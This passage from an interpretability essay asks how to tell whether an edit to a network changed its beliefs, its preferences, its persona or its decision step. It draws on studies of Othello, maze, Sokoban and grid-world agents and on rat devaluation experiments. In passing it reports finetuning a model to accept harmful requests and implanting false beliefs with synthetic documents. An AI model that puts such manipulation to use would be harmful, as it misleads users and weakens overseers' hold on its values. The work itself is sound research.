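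The effect of steering can also depend on the conversation. In a separate experiment, the same intervention could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points. If an edit changes the role a model plays, a truth probe trained beforehand may indicate a changed belief when the model has only started speaking for someone else.

### Beliefs that a model attributes to someone

A model can also keep track of a person's belief without speaking as that person. If Anna, in a story, believes a red cup is blue, the model should answer "blue" when asked what color Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what color it is. Only the second answer could express the model's own belief.

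*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks what characters believe in short stories. For example, Bob might fill a bottle with beer, then Carla might fill a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

1. As it reads, the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the markers for Carla, the cup and the coffee together.
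2. The question brings copies of the markers for Carla and the cup to the end of the prompt. The model uses them to look back for the matching set and retrieves the marker for the second drink.
3. With that marker, it looks back again and retrieves the word "coffee".

If the story adds that Carla can see Bob, a further lookback adds what Bob did to what Carla knows.

Activation patching supports this account. Prakash and colleagues took activations from the end of another story, where the right answer was the first drink, tea, and put them into the model's run on the original story. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", but patching between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those earlier layers, the patch had transferred the marker for "first drink" but not the word "tea".

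Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models distinguish what Anna believes, that a cup is blue, from the fact that it is red. They found a small set of directions, which they call a value slot, that holds a color whether it is the one Anna believes or the real one. An intervention built to change answers about belief also changed answers about reality, with 89% to 95% of its usual effect. The model keeps the two apart using other directions, active when it reads the question, that select which color to report. Swapping these "router" directions between prompts changes which of its two stored colors the model gives, but doesn't bring in a color from the other prompt.

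The work used simple templates, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether these states count as beliefs. Still, it shows how an edit could mislead, because changing the router could make a model answer "blue" about the real cup even though both stored colors stayed the same. *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that such routers also work across fiction, hypotheticals and the past. A model trained on documents that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might therefore store the claim as part of a story and then answer from that story.

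### Whose beliefs, and in which contexts?

An edit can only be clean relative to a stated bearer, such as the Assistant, and a stated range of contexts. Let ρ(c | x) be the probability that a model portrays character c in context x. The probability of an answer y is then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c \rho(c\mid x)\,P_c(y\mid x)$$

where each character's answers P_c depend on its own credences and utilities. A belief edit changes the credences of a stated character, and a preference edit changes its terminal preferences. A persona change is a third kind of edit, which changes ρ and can leave every character as it was.

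Suppose the Assistant gives the right oven temperature for a cake 95% of the time and a prankster gives it 10% of the time. If the probability that the model portrays the Assistant falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and it otherwise portrays the prankster, correct answers fall from about 94% to 19%, even though neither character's beliefs or preferences have changed.

The range of contexts matters because the same finetuning can affect behaviour very differently under different prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests. Its acceptance rate rose from zero to 100% without a system prompt, but only to 26.2% when a system prompt told it to refuse. They propose that a default persona influences all the others, so the effects of changing it spread widely, while the effects of training under an unusual persona tend to stay within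 that persona. Across 120 finetuned models, the trained behaviour tended to be more confined to its training prompt when that prompt's activations had been further from the default. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

To rule out a persona change, researchers need to test for traits that a new character would bring but the intended edit would not. If a model that uses archaic bird names also treats the telephone as a recent invention, it is probably playing a character from an earlier century. Researchers can also describe the original Assistant in the prompt. If the old beliefs and preferences both return, the edit probably changed which character the model plays by default, although a strong enough prompt might also mask a real change in the Assistant. If the network has preferences of its own, as the coin flips may indicate, researchers also need to test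 it on text outside the Assistant's turns.

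## What happens when beliefs and goals are edited inside an acting agent?

Researchers who edit a language model's beliefs can rarely check the results against an exact answer, because nobody can list everything that would follow if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. In a board game or a maze, they know the true state, what each action does and often which action is best. They can therefore work out how an agent should act after an edit to its beliefs or values, and compare that with what it does.

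### Changing the board in Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) report the Othello experiment that Chalmers discusses. They trained a small language model on 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves, written as lists of squares. The model was never shown a board, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. Two-layer probes classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

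To flip a disc, the researchers adjusted the model's activations until the probe classified the disc as the new colour. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour. The researchers repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen one onwards, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model was not just recalling familiar positions.

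Simple linear probes failed in this study, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, instead of by whether they are black or white. Adding and subtracting vectors was then enough to control the model's moves. An edit can look complicated only because the researcher describes the state differently from how the network represents it.

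This is about as clean as a belief edit gets, partly because the network learned to predict legal moves, not to win, and so had few preferences. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, and its predictions depended on many squares that didn't affect whether a move was legal. A harder test would be to flip a disc in that version and check whether it still picked strong moves for the altered board.

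### Redirecting an agent in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had been rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner of the maze during training. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network seemed to have two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it followed.

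About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. When the researchers set a single activation in one channel to a high value, the network often headed for the matching part of the maze.

The researchers measured success by the average probability (a geometric mean) of each step along the direct path to the chosen square. This average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Even at 0.695 per step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 3% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they had not found.

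Mini and colleagues describe this as changing the network's goal. But the network would behave the same way if its goal were still to reach the cheese and it now represented the cheese as being somewhere else.

The same question arises about their "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often acted just as it did when the maze had no cheese. The edit may have removed the network's belief that cheese was present, but removing its goal of reaching cheese could produce the same behavior.

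A vector taken from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. This is a better clue, because indifference to cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. Subtracting the vector seems to have removed the network's perception of cheese at a particular spot, which makes this a belief edit. Adding the vector did not make the network seek cheese more, which is what one might expect if the network already perceived the cheese. Mini and colleagues made these comparisons in only a handful of mazes, and in at least one, subtracting the vector did not have the same effect as hiding the cheese.

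They also built a vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a path further into the top right to the original maze. Adding this vector drew the network towards the corner, and they suggest that it raised the priority of going there. But the two mazes had different walls, so the vector might instead have made the network register a path that did not exist.

### Editing a plan

An agent may also store what it is going to do. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained to play the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of what its moves do. They trained two kinds of probe on its activations at each square. One predicted whether the agent would step onto the square,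 and from which direction. The other predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and which way.

Together, the probes' readings usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it more time to compute. Sometimes the agent started with an obvious but impossible route and then replaced it.

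Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the longer one. They counted the edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the longer route. The ranges below cover the three layers they edited.

| What the researchers redirected | Success with the probes' vectors | Success with random vectors |
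|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90.1% to 98.8% | 27.8% to 33.7% |
| The path of a box | 56.2% to 80.6% | 4.1% to 31.5% |

The agent still put every box on a target, so it had kept its main goal. Someone who saw only its moves might think it now preferred longer routes, or that it believed the short one was blocked.

The second possibility may be partly right. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar Sokoban network stores future moves in particular channels. At obstacles, these channels take negative values, which spread backwards along the planned path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. If Bush and colleagues' agent works in the same way, adding "never" to a square could have much the same effect as putting a wall there. Their existing probes could test this, because an agent that believed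 in a wall should also stop planning to push boxes through that square, whereas one with only a changed walking plan should still plan such pushes.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the weights connecting these channels encode how each action changes position. The network therefore stores its current plan in its activations and part of what it has learned about the effects of its moves in its weights. An editor could in principle change one without changing the other.

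### Patching one belief at a time

The agents so far could see the whole board. When part of the world is hidden, an ideal agent needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the hidden part. Suppose a machine is permanently in state A or state B, and prints the letter F 90% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B. An observer who starts with even odds and sees one F should raise the probability of A to 0.82.

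In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the signals that two simple machines with hidden memories sent each other. They proved that if an observer's beliefs about the two memories start out independent, they stay independent, so the observer can store them separately. If each memory has three states and one machine can send two different signals, separate beliefs take 7 numbers to store, while a joint belief takes 17.

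The transformers stored the beliefs separately, in different sets of directions. When the researchers replaced the belief about one machine with a belief from another sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those of a Bayesian observer with the substituted belief. Some other pairs of machines were harder to steer, and merging different signals into one could destroy the separation.

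Both edited states were beliefs, and the result may not extend to a belief and a preference. The result assumes that each machine's signals depend only on its own memory and on the signals it receives, which the observer can see. An agent's action depends on both its beliefs and its preferences, so an observer who has seen the action can learn about one from the other. Once a neighbour has seen the walker take an umbrella, learning that the walker expects a dry day makes it more likely that the walker hates getting wet. There is therefore less reason to expect a network that watches agents to store its estimates of their beliefs and preferences independently.

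Designers can separate beliefs from goals by construction, as in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, but other evidence can still limit the effect of editing a belief. Marking the agent's goal as closed reduced the predicted probability of that destination by about 0.02 when the network had seen a quarter of the agent's path, and by less when it had seen half, as the path increasingly revealed the destination.

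Large language models can also form belief states about a process that is new to them. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open-weight models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by machines with hidden states. Linear probes reconstructed the correct belief states from the models' activations, explaining between 83% and 99% of the variation in those states at the best layer. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different belief, the models' predictions shifted to match it, most reliably when the edit was in the last third of the layers. After earlier edits, later layers tended to restore the original prediction, much as the Othello network restored the original disc.

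It is harder to show that these edits changed a belief and not just the prediction of the next letter. Suppose a machine has three states that print F with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. An observer who is certain the machine is in the middle state expects F with a probability of 0.5, and so does one who thinks the other two states are equally likely. Changing the first observer's belief into the second's should change later predictions but not the next one. Balcells and colleagues tried edits that preserve the next prediction and detected their effects in later layers. They have not established whether the edits also affect predictions beyond the next letter.

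### A language model's map of its grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. At every step, the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in words, and chose one of four moves. Before the model began reasoning, a probe could identify what was in a square about 70% of the time. The resulting maps were imprecise, but they placed the model and its goal within an average of two squares of their true positions.

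The researchers used these maps to test whether bad moves came from inaccurate maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures reflect an inaccurate picture of the world rather than a lack of interest in the goal.

Some of that agreement is probably due to chance. On an open grid with the goal above and to the right, both "up" and "right" are optimal, so the model's move will often be optimal even on a wrong map. Agreement was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes, where fewer moves are optimal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the decoded maps less well than the real grid. Repeating the calculation with maps decoded from other grids would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

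A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time with activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5% with activations from afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. But it predicted sequences of five or more moves better from the earlier activations, and the map was also harder to decode after the reasoning. By the end of its reasoning, the model seems to represent mainly what to do next.

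Arghal and colleagues also added objects that might distract the model. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model always fetched the key first. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

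The model may value keys for their own sake, perhaps because keys often mean progress in the games it has read about. It may also have believed that the key would be useful. Telling it that the key opens nothing should remove that belief but not the value it places on keys.

The researchers mostly failed to edit the map. They patched in activations from grids where the model or its goal was in a different square, but this changed the model's choices only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Patching a single layer at the positions where they had read the map had no effect.

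### Dividing an agent's regret

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* put gpt-oss-20b in a single 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door, and measured its beliefs and values separately. Probes gave probabilities for the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Inverse reinforcement learning estimated the values by finding the value g of each state that best explained the model's moves, subject to the method's usual ambiguities.

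Regret is how much worse an action is than the best one available. The paper divides it into two parts. Let g(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from state s, and let E be an average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by its estimated beliefs. If the agent chooses a, its expected regret is

$$\Delta=\underbrace{\max_b E[g(s,b)]-E[g(s,a)]}_{R}+\underbrace{E\big[\max_b g(s,b)\big]-\max_b E[g(s,b)]}_{I}$$

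R is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not choosing the best action given its beliefs. I is the value it loses because it doesn't know exactly which state it is in.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to being in one square and 0.4 to being in another, and only two moves are worth considering.

| | Value if in the first square | Value if in the second square | Expected value |
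|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Best move for each square | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |

If the agent moves right, its expected regret is 5.6 − 2.6 = 3. Uncertainty accounts for 1.2 of this, because even the best single choice, moving up, is worth only 4.4. The other 1.8 is the belief-action gap, which arises because the agent moves right when its own beliefs and values favour moving up.

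The researchers made these calculations for 3,194 decisions. To see what the model would do without reasoning, they also forced it to answer immediately.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Loss from uncertainty, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fit its estimated beliefs and values better, even though its beliefs had become harder to read. The probe's accuracy on the model's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The better fit therefore doesn't seem to come from a more precise representation of the grid.

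The estimate of values is the weak point. On states it had not seen, the fitted model predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. When the estimated values are wrong, a sensible move can look like a failure to act on the agent's values. The estimate fitted better after reasoning, which alone could explain some of the fall in the gap.

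The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, so they may be on different scales. Rescaling the values doesn't change the share of regret that comes from the gap, which fell from 69% to 46%. But this share would also fall if the beliefs had only become less certain.

In a related experiment with four rooms, the researchers fitted values to the best possible moves instead of the model's own, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The model's activations evidently contained good information about which moves lead to the goal, but the model often didn't choose those moves. Probes for value can therefore mislead, because how close a square is to the goal is a fact about the grid, and a network can represent that fact without having reaching the goal as an aim.

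### Does the model act on what it knows?

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the estimated values. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, and the model may have worked out that the way was blocked only when asked.

The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. On average, its choice changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. They could compare 682 of these changes with the model's answers to six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. At least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of them. When the model switched from a good move to a bad one, all six answers often stayed correct. Its beliefs could still have changed about something the questions didn't cover,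 such as the length of a route.

Changing the text of the reasoning had a large effect on the model's choice of move. In one test, the researchers combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that fitted the inserted reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that fitted the grid.

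In another test, researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing activations had a much smaller effect. The researchers edited them at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could measure fairly well how decided the model was.

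| Edit to the activations | How often the model chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Steering towards a move | 3.6% |
| Steering in a random direction | 3.6% |
| Replacing a few directions with those from another decision | 0% |
| Replacing everything at one layer | 20.8% |

These failures are less surprising than they look, because a site that shows how decided a model is may not control what it decides. The researchers had no direction already known to steer this model, and they caution that other layers or methods might work.

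The text edits worked, but they don't show which part of the agent changed. Reasoning borrowed from another decision may describe the model as standing in a different square, which would give it a false belief. A sentence that calls a move correct might change what the model thinks about the grid, or it might change the model's choice of move without changing its beliefs or values. Asking the model immediately after each edit where it was and what surrounded it would help separate these effects.

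### The step from belief and preference to action

Expected utility theory simply assumes that an agent takes the action with the highest score, but real agents need some process that turns the scores into an action. A common way to describe it, which *The belief-action gap in language model agents* uses to infer values, is

$$P(a)\propto e^{\beta\,EU(a)}$$

where β controls how closely the agent follows its scores. In the example above, moving up scores 4.4 and moving right scores 2.6. With β = 1, an agent choosing between the two moves up 86% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so only 54% of the time, although it believes and values exactly what it did before.

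We can't tell from choices alone whether an edit changed β or the agent's preferences, because dividing β by ten has the same effect as dividing every utility by ten. An edit that only made an agent more erratic could therefore look as if it had made the agent care less about everything.

An agent's decision process can also contain plans that are separate from its beliefs and goals. Bush and colleagues changed a Sokoban agent's moves by editing the route it intended to take, without giving it a new goal. If the same can happen in a language model, a steering vector that reliably changes what the model does may change neither a belief nor a preference.

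A successful edit can also go unnoticed. The model gpt-oss-20b sometimes walked into walls it could correctly report, so a model might still walk left after an edit convinces it that there is a wall on its left. A researcher who looked only at its movement might wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

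## What experiment would show that an edit changed only one of the two?

Psychologists who study animals have long faced a similar problem. A rat that stops pressing a lever may no longer want the food, or it may no longer expect the lever to produce it. Psychologists can't ask the rat which is true, so they change either the food or the lever and see how the rat responds. Researchers can test an edit to a neural network the same way, and they can also question the network and look inside it.

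### Changing the food or the lever

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a strict standard they first proposed in 1990. They argue that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both a desire and a belief about what the action will cause.

Outcome devaluation tests for the desire. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such experiment with food and illness, by Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill whenever they ate the pellets, while other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. In the test that followed, the lever produced nothing, so the rats couldn't learn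 during the test that pressing it led to a food they now disliked. The rats made ill after eating the pellets still pressed less than the others. They must have combined what they remembered about the lever with their new attitude to the pellets.

Contingency degradation tests whether an animal presses a lever because it believes that pressing brings food. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains, the experimenter starts delivering the food whether or not the animal presses. The animal has no less reason to like the food, but pressing no longer makes a difference, so it presses less.

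Many experiments use two levers that produce different foods, so one lever can serve as a control. A rat that was merely tired would press both levers less. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats cut back on the lever for the devalued food relative to the other lever.

Even devaluation might work by changing a belief. After sugar is paired with illness, a rat might dislike the taste, or it might like the taste as much as before but expect to be ill afterwards. Balleine and Dickinson reasoned that an expectation of illness should reduce pressing after a single pairing, whereas a change in liking should reduce it only after the rat tastes the sugar again and finds it unpleasant. In their experiments, only rats that had tasted it again pressed less. But Robert Rescorla found an effect without further tasting.

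Balleine and colleagues' 2005 experiments suggest why the results differed. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After the solution was paired once with illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as before. After they tasted the solution again, they also performed the first action less, while the second did not change further. So whether an experimenter detects a change in value can depend on how close the tested action is to the reward.

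Sometimes a change in how much an animal values something doesn't affect its choices. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats ate much less of a food that had been paired with illness, even in the box where they had worked for it, but they pressed the lever for it as often as before. Someone who measured only lever pressing would have concluded that the devaluation had failed. Heyes and Dickinson similarly warn that thirst changes how hard rats work for sugar solution only if they have previously consumed it while thirsty.

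Behaviour can also look purposeful without depending on a belief about its effects. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a light because the light had always signalled food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pigeon eventually stopped, so food followed the light again, which made the pigeon start pecking again. An animal that understood that pecking prevented the food from coming would not keep repeating this cycle.

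Passing the tests doesn't require elaborate reasoning either. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that learned associations between actions and outcomes can account for choices that seem to combine beliefs and desires. This isn't a problem for testing edits, because beliefs and desires are defined here by the functions they serve.

### Changing rewards or routes for people

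Experiments on people can distinguish between the planner, the cached-value learner and the agent with successor features. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a common task. Participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the last two pictures of each sequence, with one of two changes. In reward revaluation, the two final rewards swap. In transition revaluation, the final pictures swap between sequences, each keeping its reward. Finally, participants say which of the two first pictures they prefer.

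Either change should reverse this preference. As at the junction, a planner would adapt to either change, a cached-value learner would adapt to neither, and an agent with successor features would adapt only to the new rewards. Psychologists tested 58people, who adapted to both changes but more fully to the new rewards. A mixture of planning and something like successor features best explained their behavior.

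A further condition, policy revaluation, helps to rule out the possibility that people simply learn about rewards faster than about transitions. Participants learn about a large new reward that should change which way they turn halfway through a route, and therefore which route they choose at the start. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulated a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. That planner should do well in this condition, which requires learning only about a reward, but people adapted about as poorly as they did when the transitions changed.

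In these tasks, "reward revaluation" changes a fact about what a picture earns. The participants presumably want points as much as before. Making a rat ill after it eats is closer to a true preference edit. A test for networks therefore has to separate what an outcome leads to from how much the network values it for its own sake.

### An agent with two depots

Suppose a language model agent has to collect one crate from either the North depot or the South depot. Each crate contains medicine or blankets. The agent has a credence of 0.9 that the North crate contains medicine and 0.2 that the South crate does. Medicine is worth 10 to it, blankets are worth 4, and getting nothing is worth 0. All the figures about this agent are illustrative.

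| | Credence in medicine at North | Credence in medicine at South | Worth of medicine | Worth of blankets | EU of North | EU of South | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | North |
| Belief edited | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 5.2 | 9.4 | South |
| Preference edited | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 4.6 | 8.8 | South |
| Both edited | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4 | 10 | 8.8 | 4.6 | North |

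Either edit alone sends the agent to the South depot. Researchers could tell the edits apart by taking four kinds of measurement before and after each one.

1. Reports and bets about the facts. They ask how likely it is that the North crate contains medicine. They also offer the agent a ticket that pays if it does, or a ticket that pays with a stated probability, and raise that probability until the agent switches. With a credence of 0.9 it should switch at 0.9.

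2. Choices between outcomes stated as certain. They offer a crate of medicine or a crate of blankets, with no depots involved. To measure strength as well as order, they offer blankets for sure against a stated chance of medicine and otherwise nothing. The original agent should take the gamble if the chance exceeds 40%. The description must also settle what happens to the crate afterwards, because an agent that came to believe the medicine had expired would choose blankets without any change in its terminal preferences.

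3. Choices that do and don't depend on the edited fact. The choice between North and South depends on it. A choice between an East depot and a West depot, whose contents the prompt states, does not. The belief edit should leave the second choice alone and the preference edit should reverse it.

4. Choices after decisive evidence. The agent opens both crates and sees medicine at North and blankets at South. If only its belief had changed, it should go back to choosing North. If its preference had changed, it should still choose South.

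The fourth measurement works only if the agent believes the evidence it sees. Models kept believing most of the claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted with synthetic documents, even after hearing arguments against them, so researchers should ask about the crate again after showing the agent the evidence. If it still gives a probability of 0.2, researchers can't tell from its choice whether its preferences changed.

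The next table adds two other edits that would send the agent South. One is a persona change that makes the model play a Victorian quartermaster who has the same information about the depots but prefers blankets. The other is a decision-step edit that pushes the agent towards the South depot whatever it believes or wants.

| Test | No edit | Belief edit | Preference edit | Persona change | Decision-step edit |
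|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in medicine at North | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Medicine or blankets, both certain | Medicine | Medicine | Blankets | Blankets | Medicine |
| North or South | North | South | South | South | South |
| East (medicine) or West (blankets), contents stated | East | East | West | West | East |
| North or South, after opening both crates | North | North | South | South | South |
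| Unrelated facts and tastes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged |
| North or South, with the original agent described in the prompt | North | South | South | North | South |

The first five tests can't distinguish this persona change from a preference edit, so the last two are necessary. A decision-step edit could also make the agent more erratic, which would move every choice towards an even split while its reported credences stayed the same.

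Researchers could also try to change a value through experience, as with the rats. Williams proposes letting a model explore the emoji maze without any rewards in the text, and steering it along the functional welfare axis after each move, positively for one kind of tile and negatively for another. Researchers would then stop steering and test whether the model still sought the first kind of tile. They would also run the experiment with the two signals reversed. Even if this worked, they would still need to ask the model what it expected the tiles to do.

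### A matrix of cross-effects

The results for a belief edit and a preference edit fit into a two-by-two matrix:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \dfrac{\Delta_u(\text{belief edit})}{\Delta_u(\text{preference edit})}\\[2ex] \dfrac{\Delta_p(\text{preference edit})}{\Delta_p(\text{belief edit})} & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here Δp is the average size of the change in a set of credences, and Δu is the average size of the change in a set of utilities. The rows are the two edits and the columns are what they changed. Each entry is an edit's effect as a share of the effect of a deliberate edit of that kind. If both edits are clean, the entries off the diagonal are zero.

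Suppose the belief edit changes the credences by 0.7 and the difference in worth between medicine and blankets by 0.6, while the preference edit changes the credences by 0.07 and the difference in worth by 12. The top right entry is 0.6/12, or 0.05, and the bottom left is 0.07/0.7, or 0.1. Researchers have to fix the scale of the utilities before comparing them, for instance by setting two outcomes that the edit should not affect at 0 and 10. They should also leave out credences that a perfect edit would change, such as the agent's predictions of its own choices.

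An unchanged model can appear to have cross-effects because its answers vary. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, estimate how much apparent change to expect from this alone. They compare one later report with the average of five earlier ones. If single reports have a spread of σ_A before and σ_C after, the expected size of the difference is

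$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_A^2/5}$$

If both spreads are 0.1, this comes to about 0.09. The preference edit's apparent effect of 0.07 on the agent's credences is smaller than that, so it would not be evidence of a cross-effect, and the researchers would need more samples.

Yamin and colleagues used this method to test whether changing the stakes of a decision changed what six small models believed. The models first estimated a probability, such as a student's chance of dropping out. They then saw the same evidence with various costs for offering unnecessary help and for failing to help. The costs have no bearing on whether the student will drop out, but when the models answered without reasoning, their estimates moved by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond the expected noise. Training the models to keep their original estimates and act on them cut this shift to between 0.02 and 0.12.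 The results show that an edit to a model's preferences could easily disturb its credences, but they don't show what such an edit would do, because the costs were only stated in a prompt.

### Combining the two edits

When the agent has both edits, expected utility theory predicts that it will choose North again, because it now believes that North has the blankets and it wants blankets. Two edits that each simply pushed it South would make it even more likely to choose South.

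The prediction can be made exact. The difference in expected utility between the depots is

$$EU(\text{North})-EU(\text{South})=(p_N-p_S)(u_M-u_B)$$

where p_N and p_S are the credences in medicine at each depot, and u_M and u_B are the worth of medicine and blankets. A belief edit changes the first factor and a preference edit the second. If the log odds of choosing North are proportional to this difference, then

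$$L_{\text{both}}=\frac{L_{\text{belief}}\times L_{\text{preference}}}{L_{\text{none}}}$$

where each L is the log odds after the edit named. Suppose the log odds are 2 without an edit, −2 after the belief edit and −1 after a weaker preference edit. With both edits they should be 1, which means the agent chooses North 73% of the time. If the edits were independent pushes, their effects would add up to log odds of −5, and the agent would choose North less than 1% of the time.

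Researchers can run this test without knowing the agent's credences or utilities. But the agent must be equally consistent in all four conditions, and any bias towards the option listed first would distort the calculation unless researchers vary the order and average the log odds.

*Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* describes a precedent in rats. Researchers swapped which lever produced which food, then devalued one of the foods. A rat that combined the two changes would avoid the lever that now produced the devalued food.

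Højmark and colleagues ran something close to the combination test on their versions of gpt-oss-120b. The same documents pushed the versions towards different coding styles, depending on which authority each version aimed to please. Separate pushes towards one style would not produce this difference.

Before testing an edited agent, researchers should check that the unedited one can combine beliefs and values supplied in a prompt. The models Yamin and colleagues tested often couldn't do this. If the penalty is 100 for unnecessary help and 1,000 for failing to give needed help, a model should help whenever it thinks the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Such a model could fail the combination test even if each edit changed only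 its target.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the labels are right. An edit that made the agent always choose the option it valued least would replace medicine with blankets in every choice, and would combine with the belief edit just as a preference edit would. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about reversed planners applies here, so the remaining evidence has to come from inside the network.

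### Controls

Researchers should compare a steering vector with random directions of the same size. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, random directions redirected the agent as often as the steering vector did. A comparable control for finetuning is a model trained on the same number of documents about an unrelated claim.

An edit may also damage a model's ability to answer at all. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the balance between two opposite answers from the total probability that the model gives either one. Suppose the agent originally writes "North" with a probability of 0.72 and "South" with a probability of 0.18. After strong steering, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.08. The odds have reversed from 4:1 to 1:4, which looks like a successful edit, but the agent now writes something else 90% of the time. In their experiments on two models,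 increasing the steering strength shifted the balance steadily at first, and then the balance levelled off. The total probability of the two answers was highest with almost no steering.

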